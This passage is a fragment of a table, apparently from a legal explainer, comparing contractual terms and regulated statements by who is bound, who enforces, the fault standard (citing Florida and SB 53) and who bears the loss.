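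| Term | The business that promised it | The other party to its contract | None | The seller up to any valid cap, and the buyer above it |
| Regulated statement | The business that published it, and sometimes its officers | Mainly a public authority | Varies: Florida can get an order without proving fault, while SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith | The person harmed, unless the authority obtains compensation |
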